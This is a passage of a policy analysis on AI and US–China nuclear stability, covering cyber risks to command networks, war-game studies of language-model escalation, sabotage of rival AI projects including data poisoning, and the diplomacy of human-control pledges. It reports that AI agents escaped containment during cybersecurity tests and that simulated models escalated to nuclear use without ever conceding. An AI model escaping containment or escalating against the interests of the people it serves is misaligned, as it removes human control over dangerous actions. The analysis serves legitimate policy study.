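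AI agents would make such incidents harder to explain. Suppose an American agent ordered to map a port's computers followed a connection into a Chinese command network. Washington could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the intrusion, but Beijing could not confirm it. Xiao Qian, in the Tsinghua CISS collection, warns that governments may increasingly mistake a system failure for hostile intent.

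Jiang proposes that the two countries explore a commitment not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command, including by corrupting the data a model learns from (data poisoning). A promise limited to AI systems would, oddly, leave an older radio link unprotected. A ban on cyber attacks against any part of nuclear command would be simpler and would not require anyone to define AI. The harder problem, as Jiang recognises, is that many parts of these networks also serve civilian or conventional military purposes. An attacker would need to know which parts are used for nuclear command to avoid them, but a government that listed them would be giving its rival a set of targets.

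### Language models as advisers in a crisis

Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon did so recently in Iran. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of that war, and AI helped to track and assign them. These were conventional operations, but Shanahan warns that such uses of AI can also shape what a president reads before a nuclear decision.

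Researchers have studied how language models behave in international crises by having them play the leaders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Another 2024 experiment, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Both studies used models that are now long out of date.

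In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both players moved at the same time, and the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

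At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. The table shows how often each model reached these levels as a player.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

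Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the game's accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear step, including threats and alerts, the other reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

The game's rules help explain the 95% figure, which has attracted the most attention. A player gained territory by choosing a more violent action than its opponent, and a large enough gain won the game. Nuclear weapons were therefore a good way to win, and using them had no real-world consequences. No people played under the same rules, so the tournament cannot show that human leaders would have been more restrained in it. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every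 finding. Developers have since replaced all three models.

In war games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not account for the whole change. Even so, a military choosing an AI adviser could misjudge how a model would behave when a president had minutes to decide if it tested the model only in exercises without time pressure.

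The simulation is least informative about how a military would use such a model. An analyst would ask it to summarise reports or compare options, and others would see the results before anyone acted. A model that plays an aggressive president in a game may still write a sober summary. But it may also describe an opponent's caution as weakness, as Claude did in one game shortly before GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. A summary with that mistake could mislead a leader even if it recommended nothing.

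The commentary in AI Frontiers regards the subject as a distraction because militaries keep AI away from nuclear decisions. Like Horowitz, it argues that leaders will not give up such a decision. It adds that militaries want AI for finding moving targets, whereas planners usually choose nuclear targets in advance, and cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Public requests are weak evidence about secret programmes. The argument about leaders' motives is persuasive, but it applies to the decision itself and is less reassuring about the intelligence behind it. The same commentary warns that AI could cause leaders to misjudge an enemy.

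### Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead

A government might also act before a rival's AI had done anything at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* offers the best-known analysis of this danger. One of its three authors, Eric Schmidt, had earlier led the American commission that proposed the pledge of human control. They call their theory mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. It runs as follows:

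1. A state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals feel threatened whatever happens. If the project succeeds, the state might develop weapons that cancel their nuclear deterrents, and if it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals therefore prepare to stop the project. They could begin with spying and secret sabotage, such as tampering with training data, and go on to open cyber attacks on a data centre's power or cooling, then missile strikes and finally wider hostilities.
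4. The state cannot reliably protect its project. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.
5. Expecting sabotage, each state gives up the attempt to get there first.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this position, but that it needs maintenance. They want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and leave those centres unfortified, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They also suggest that an AI system could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it was complying, so that human inspectors would learn no secrets. This might ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has prevented many arms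 agreements, but both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI and whoever built it.

Much of the theory depends on whether rivals can see the projects they are supposed to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and was sufficiently able to sabotage them. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage for that information, and write that a single unknown flaw in an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most companies. Yet they also want developers to protect their models from terrorists and other thieves. Security good enough to do that would also make it harder for a rival government to spy, and that government might become more fearful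 because it knew less.

Secret sabotage also works poorly as a deterrent, because a company that mistakes it for a software fault does not learn to fear more of it. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in how often training goes wrong for ordinary reasons, since this gives saboteurs cover. But the same ambiguity could lead a government to blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate, which would be a worse mistake.

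The proposal does not set a threshold for sabotage. Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent the use of a weapon, an event nobody could overlook. Under the proposal, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that state's project poses an unacceptable risk, so the threshold depends on the most nervous government. One possible threshold is research that AI systems carry out without human help, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider especially dangerous. Developers would probably approach it gradually, as people did less and less of the work, and an outsider could not easily tell when a company had crossed it.

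*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that missile strikes are probably unnecessary and that states could threaten other assets. A missile attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would still be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, and its government would have minutes to work out what the missile carried.

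Suppose, for illustration, that a government rates the harm it would suffer from falling decisively behind a rival at 100, from carrying out secret sabotage at 5 and from launching a missile attack at 60, and that either action would be certain to prevent the rival's lead. It would gain from sabotage if it thought the chance of such a lead was above 5%, but from a missile attack only if it thought the chance was above 60%. If better computer security ruled out sabotage, attacks would therefore be rarer but much more dangerous. If the government rated the harm of falling behind at 1,000, it would gain from a missile attack at any chance above 6%.

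Beliefs about the value of a lead in AI therefore matter. AI Frontiers notes that China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads, yet leaders seem to regard falling behind in AI as a total loss. They may be wrong about AI. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview, the United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia but still cannot dictate to it, because Russia can threaten nuclear retaliation. By the same reasoning, a lead in AI would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it removed that threat. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that a very large lead could make a disarming strike possible but too uncertain to justify the risk.

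Even a mistaken fear can start a crisis. In the 1950s Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and neither existed. A supposed AI gap would be harder to disprove, because outsiders can count bombers but cannot easily measure what a secret model can do.

### The case for including frontier AI

Supporters of a broader agenda can argue that these dangers concern retaliation and decisions under pressure, which are the central subjects of strategic stability. A dialogue limited to AI inside nuclear command would miss most of them, such as an AI agent that strayed into a command network from outside.

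Nuclear officials also have relevant experience running hotlines, negotiating notices of missile tests and arguing for decades about which actions an opponent might mistake for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow heavily from this history, including the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over other countries' territory. AI specialists are unlikely to have handled a possibly false warning while a rival's forces were on alert.

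Among Chinese scholars, Jiang makes the clearest case for inclusion. He wants Beijing and Washington to resume their strategic stability dialogue and use it to identify ways leaders could lose control, naming frontier models, AI agents and third-party interference. He also asks how each country perceives the other's strengths in AI. Some experts believe AI favours whoever attacks first, and he suggests the two governments discuss whether they agree. That is a question about crisis stability, so it would suit nuclear officials.

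Perry World House (2026) argues that governments may find it easier to agree on issues where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on many other questions about either. It also argues that AI's military consequences "run through organizations rather than through the capabilities of any individual model". If so, diplomats could discuss training, procedures and staff roles, which change more slowly than software.

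### The case against

The main objection to putting frontier AI on the agenda is that governments have less control over models than over missiles. Governments order and own missiles, but private companies decide when to train and release most frontier models. A government that promised restraint would need legal power over those companies, or at least their cooperation. Models are also harder to contain than missiles, because a thief can copy one in hours and no government can recall one after its developer publishes it.

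Hendrycks and colleagues' partial answer is to control the advanced chips that models run on, as governments control uranium. Chips are physical objects that governments can count and track. But American restrictions on selling them to China helped sour the 2024 AI talks, so a stability dialogue that covered chips would bring in one of the most bitter disputes between the two countries.

Models also change too fast for traditional negotiations. START took more than six years to negotiate, and all three models that Payne tested were out of date within a year of his study. Armed forces adopt models more slowly, which gives negotiators more time for models in military use, but a rival's breakthrough can cause fear before any military adopts it. For example, many Americans called the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a "Sputnik moment".

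The most serious difficulty with putting frontier general-purpose AI on the agenda is its civilian uses. Limiting general-purpose models would affect medicine, research and most office work, whereas limiting missile warheads costs the economy almost nothing. Few governments would let nuclear negotiators decide on such limits, and the negotiators would know little about what they were giving up.

Other Chinese scholars are more cautious than Jiang. Sun Chenghao, in the Tsinghua CISS collection, considers nuclear weapons too sensitive for much openness in the near term. On military matters, he would build on the existing principle of human control, and he would leave unreliable model outputs and loss of control over advanced AI to civilian talks. He also considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Qi Haotian would address the fear of a disarming strike with promises not to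 use nuclear weapons first, which would not require regulating AI. The United States has long refused to make such a promise.

The two countries also describe their work on AI differently. In the same collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that American policy concentrates on breakthroughs in the most capable models, while China's strategic documents do not use the term "artificial general intelligence" and emphasise applying AI throughout the economy. Lu is describing government policy, and some Chinese companies may have other aims. Even so, Chinese officials might reject an agenda item about a race to superintelligence because it would imply that their government is in one.

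### What an agenda item would have to specify

"Frontier AI" is too broad an agenda item for a stability dialogue because it would bring in chip sales, medicine and employment. Officials could make more progress by discussing particular effects on nuclear forces. For each danger, the table lists a possible commitment and the main question officials would have to settle in the text.

| Danger | Possible commitment | What the text would have to settle |
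|---|---|---|
| Tracking of submarines and mobile launchers | Discuss which tracking activities each side considers threatening | How to do this without revealing where the forces hide |
| Cyber attacks on command networks | No attacks on nuclear command, with or without AI | How to treat networks that also carry conventional orders |
| Language models as advisers | Exchange methods for testing models, including under deadlines | Which staffs and tasks the exchange covers |
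| Fear of a decisive lead | No physical attacks on data centres, and a channel for questions about large projects | Which projects are large enough, and who answers for the companies |

The commitment on command networks looks the most practical. It would protect something both governments value, nuclear officials understand the systems involved, and no company would have to change its products. Neither side could fully verify compliance, because spies rarely admit to an intrusion, so the commitment would need a procedure for accidents. If one government's AI agent entered the other's command network by mistake, the text should require that government to notify the other promptly that the agent was its own, that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and that operators had stopped it. The text should also name the offices that would send and receive the notice.

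The last row of the table fits the strategic stability agenda least well. Questions about a company's training project require AI expertise and would belong more naturally in the American–Chinese "super intelligence" dialogue. But nuclear officials have good reason to discuss attacks on data centres before one happens, because the country under attack might respond with its armed forces.

For any of these items, governments would have to decide who attends. Diplomats and officers could negotiate a promise about command networks, but comparing tests of language models would require technical staff and probably advice from developers. Any agreed text should describe what a system does, such as entering a network without a person's approval, instead of naming a model or setting a computing threshold that would soon be out of date. It should also set a date, perhaps a year ahead, for officials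 to check whether the wording still fits the technology.

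## Whether nuclear risk reduction helps or burdens AI diplomacy

Some AI dangers may belong on the agenda of nuclear talks, but putting them there could still slow the rest of AI diplomacy. Events since 2021 allow a rough test of how supporters and critics think this approach affects AI diplomacy. The critics are most convincing about AI proposals made inside nuclear forums. The supporters' main example, the affirmation Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, is weaker evidence than they suggest.

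### How a nuclear pledge could open the way

Supporters argue first that leaders give up little by promising not to let a machine decide on nuclear war, because hardly any of them want to. AI Frontiers notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to delegate such decisions. In *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, expects agreement on conventional weapons to be much harder, because automation can give a decisive advantage on the battlefield.

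Rivals could therefore start with the nuclear pledge and build on it. Their officials would get to know one another and learn what each side means by "human control". They would also have an agreed sentence that later texts could extend to other weapons. If the pledge helps in this way, its negotiators should reappear in later talks, and later texts should build on that sentence or use terms the governments have defined together.

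### How the nuclear link could get in the way

Critics expect AI talks linked to nuclear issues to get caught up in disputes over Taiwan, Ukraine, missile defence and the size of arsenals. Any dispute serious enough to stop the nuclear talks would then stop the AI talks too. A nuclear forum also brings together nuclear-armed countries and officials who know about warheads, which leaves out most governments and all the companies that build AI.

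Critics also fear that governments will announce a pledge and then avoid harder work. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a SIPRI paper, Su and Chernavskikh (2025) found that existing initiatives had concentrated on human control of nuclear decisions and that no dedicated framework covered the other problems AI raises for nuclear weapons. They want governments to decide how much human control to require and which uses of AI to rule out. Their finding does not show, however, that governments would have done the harder work if the pledge had been unavailable.

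### Proposals for extending the pledge

In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler suggested that the two presidents first reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Experts from both governments would then work out what that promise means in practice, and the two countries would extend their AI talks to conventional weapons. Stokes and Remler wanted the two militaries to discuss cases such as an AI system attacking the wrong computer network, or an autonomous ship colliding with one from the other country.

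Stokes and Remler call military AI the "most tractable" AI issue between the United States and China, since both want to avoid unintended escalation. Misuse of AI is harder to address because the governments distrust each other over COVID-19 and Chinese surveillance of dissidents, and their companies compete for the world market. Stokes and Remler concede that China has a poor record of keeping promises, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. That record is a better reason to choose commitments whose breach would do limited harm than to refuse to talk.

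In September 2026, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published their own proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted to bar AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

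These rules would stop a machine from attacking nuclear command on its own, but a person could still order the attack, and the country under attack would be in much the same danger. The rules address accidents, and governments would need a separate promise to rule out deliberate attacks.

Jiang's hotline would let a government say that an operation by its AI was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, but calls might go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks China's leaders may need days to agree on a response and that junior officers will not speak before then. A written notice would partly solve this, because the recipient could read it without replying. But if a Chinese system malfunctioned, a notice from Beijing might arrive days late. The two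 governments could agree in advance on a short message that duty officers may send without asking their leaders.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. This would fill a gap, but it could make the pledge harder to extend to Russia, which, according to the Arms Control Association, opposes using that term in international agreements. Sun Chenghao, in the Tsinghua CISS collection, wants China and the United States to encourage Russia, Britain and France to adopt their nuclear principle. All three already have their own pledges, so they would mainly be adopting a common text.

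### Did Lima lead to Shenzhen?

The Lima affirmation covers only nuclear use, whereas the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 covers all major military operations, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This is the kind of widening that supporters of the nuclear route predict. The September 2026 summit was an intermediate step. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes the Chinese summary of the summit as saying that "AI must be kept under human control", and sees a similarity to the Lima affirmation.

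The phrase predates Lima, though. China had applied it to weapons in general since 2021, and did so again at the A Coruña summit in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The Pentagon already required human judgment over the use of force, so the two governments could have reached the Shenzhen understanding by comparing existing policies.

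The working contacts do not fit the predicted order either. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019, five years before Lima, and Brookings credits it with preparing the affirmation made there. If so, general talks about AI and national security led to the nuclear affirmation. The official contacts mostly did not last. Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng prepared the 2026 dialogue, rather than the officials who had led the Geneva talks.

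Shared vocabulary has a similar history. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts published their first list before Lima and have added only ten terms since, the latest in January 2026. Jiang was still asking for a definition of human control that September.

Another explanation for Shenzhen is that leaders had become more interested in AI itself. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that before the Beijing summit, Bessent described the previous month's developments as "a step change in the power of one large language model". He wanted to keep such models from terrorists and criminals. That summer, CNAS notes, four American developers disclosed that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. These events give Washington a reason to want a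 dialogue and an incident channel even if Biden and Xi had never discussed nuclear weapons.

They explain the military part of the understanding less well, since Bessent had been talking about criminals and terrorists. The 2024 Lima pledge may have helped with that part. Before the Beijing summit, Chinese analysts thought the leaders might discuss the pledge in more detail, according to *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026), so people close to the subject clearly still saw it as a starting point. But neither government reported such a discussion in May, and Bessent did not mention Lima when he described what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen.

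How much Lima contributed to the understanding depends on how likely the understanding would have been without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Lima raised the chance of reaching it from 40% to 50% and could only have helped. Out of every 50 cases in which the presidents reached the understanding, they would have reached it anyway in 40, so the chance that Lima made the difference is 20%. If the chance without Lima had been only 10%, the chance that Lima made the difference would be 80%.

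The higher of the two starting estimates seems more plausible because both governments already had compatible policies and new reasons to discuss AI, but the public evidence is inconclusive. A briefing paper or early draft modeled on the Lima sentence would change this assessment considerably, but nobody has released one.

### Have nuclear disputes stopped AI talks?

A halt in nuclear talks has also stopped discussion of AI once, when the United States paused its stability dialogue with Russia in 2022, but that dialogue had barely covered AI. After the invasion of Ukraine, a separate AI dialogue would probably have ended too.

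China's suspension of nuclear consultations in July 2024 is a better test, because the AI talks were separate. The suspension did not prevent the Lima affirmation four months later. There was no second meeting of the AI dialogue, but there had been none in the two months before the suspension either. Fudan University links the dialogue's lapse to the start of Trump's second term and does not mention the nuclear dispute.

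AI talks have a serious dispute of their own, over chips, which removing the nuclear link would not resolve. Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether the two countries are sincere about AI dialogue. Yet the chip dispute did not prevent agreement in November 2026. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Leaders who want an agreement can evidently set a dispute aside. The declaration on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin issued that week likewise mentions neither the war in Ukraine nor the war in Iran, as EconoTimes points out.

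Critics have stronger evidence from larger forums. In the P5 process, Russia and China resist new commitments for reasons unrelated to AI, and proposals on AI meet the same resistance. In the UN General Assembly in December 2025, the resolution on AI in nuclear command won 49 fewer votes than the general resolution on military AI adopted the same day. The comparison is imperfect because the nuclear text also made firmer demands, but its subject clearly reduced its support.

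Earlier cases in space and cyber suggest that linking two agreements does most harm when one is conditional on the other, as START was on missile defence. No government has made an AI agreement conditional on nuclear concessions, so a similar deadlock is not the immediate danger. The US–Russian cyber working group is a closer parallel. It lapsed after the Crimea crisis, while the message line stayed open. Washington and Beijing could give their AI incident channel its own staff and procedures so that it keeps working if their dialogue stops.

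### Who takes part, and what they leave undone

Nuclear officials have not taken over AI diplomacy, despite fears that they would. Arms control officials led neither the Geneva talks of 2024 nor the preparations for the 2026 dialogue. China's structure would allow this, since the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles, according to AsiaOne. In Washington, responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. The people running the dialogue may now know too little about nuclear command to deal well with military AI.

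It is harder to judge whether the pledges have replaced more demanding work, though there is some evidence that they have. Washington and Beijing announced no steps to implement the Lima sentence in the following year. According to CNAS, China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth. A year after that, they reached a new understanding without having publicly said how they would carry out the old one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the new one would work either.

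The Western nuclear powers also cited their pledge when they opposed the UN resolution urging them to implement it, but they would probably have voted the same way without the pledge. The change of American administration is enough to explain the lack of follow-up to Lima. So the pledges may have made inaction easier to defend, but nobody has identified a project that a government dropped because of its pledge.

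### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an agreement with no link to nuclear diplomacy, is a useful comparison. It came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, ten days before the Shenzhen summit. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives a fuller list of nine countries and nine companies, which adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI.

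The signatories promised much more detailed work on frontier models than any nuclear pledge contains:

- governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, and publish findings that are not sensitive;
- developers will disclose known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate", and be able to shut models down, including during training;
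- governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all parties will share information about serious incidents.

The text refers to nuclear weapons only indirectly, when it mentions people misusing AI in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains, and it does not address who decides to launch. Seven of the nine governments have no nuclear weapons, so a forum limited to nuclear powers would have excluded them, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

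The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bessent joined the discussions, so Washington was willing to talk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The detailed wording also gives developers wide discretion, allowing them to decide that independent testing is inappropriate in a particular case. Like Washington and Beijing, the signatories have yet to agree on how to classify incidents.

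Leaving nuclear weapons out was therefore not enough to bring in the two leading AI powers. The number of participants seems to have mattered more than the subject:

| Text | Participants | Nuclear commitment? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 governments | Yes | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima affirmation, November 2024 | Two governments | Yes | Agreed | Agreed |
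| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Two governments | No | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | No | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China joined both bilateral agreements, one nuclear and one not, and neither of the larger ones. The American pattern is less consistent and changed with the administration, since Trump opposes global rules on AI. Four texts are a small sample, and there are exceptions, such as in 2024, when China and the United States co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. But whether an agreement was bilateral explains these results better than whether it included a nuclear promise.

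The two routes also address different problems. A frontier developer can promise to shut down its model, but a defence ministry cannot make that promise for it. Only a government can promise who will order a nuclear strike. The United States was free to pursue both routes in the same month, so nuclear diplomacy probably did not use up the attention or goodwill that the Paris Call needed.

### Whether AI can help nuclear diplomacy instead

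Perry World House reverses the usual argument by suggesting, in a project announced in November 2026, that nuclear risk reduction might "piggyback" on the momentum behind AI cooperation. It doubts that Cold War arms control can work among three nuclear peers, and argues that concern about AI has already produced modest progress on nuclear risks outside traditional arms control. It is looking for measures that Beijing, as one of the world's two leaders in AI, might accept.

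The Lima agreement supports this version better than the original. China accepted a sentence on nuclear weapons there as part of a statement on AI, while it was refusing nuclear consultations. Agreement that autumn would have been much less likely outside a discussion of AI, though the gain for nuclear diplomacy was small.

In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in a declaration that does not mention AI. This is evidence against the idea that discussing AI helps nuclear diplomacy, because the larger step in nuclear diplomacy did not involve AI. Both subjects advanced in the same week, but no public evidence shows that progress on one led to progress on the other.

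China's status may explain why the approach worked in Lima. In Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, three CNAS researchers, including Paul Scharre, argue that Beijing wants to discuss AI because it can help write the rules from the start, which it could not do for Cold War arms control. That motive could make China more willing to discuss warning software or cyberattacks on command networks, where its skill in AI matters, but it gives China little reason to accept limits on its warheads. The chance to help write AI rules would also do little to attract Russia, which has no comparable position in AI and gets most of its influence in these talks from its nuclear arsenal.
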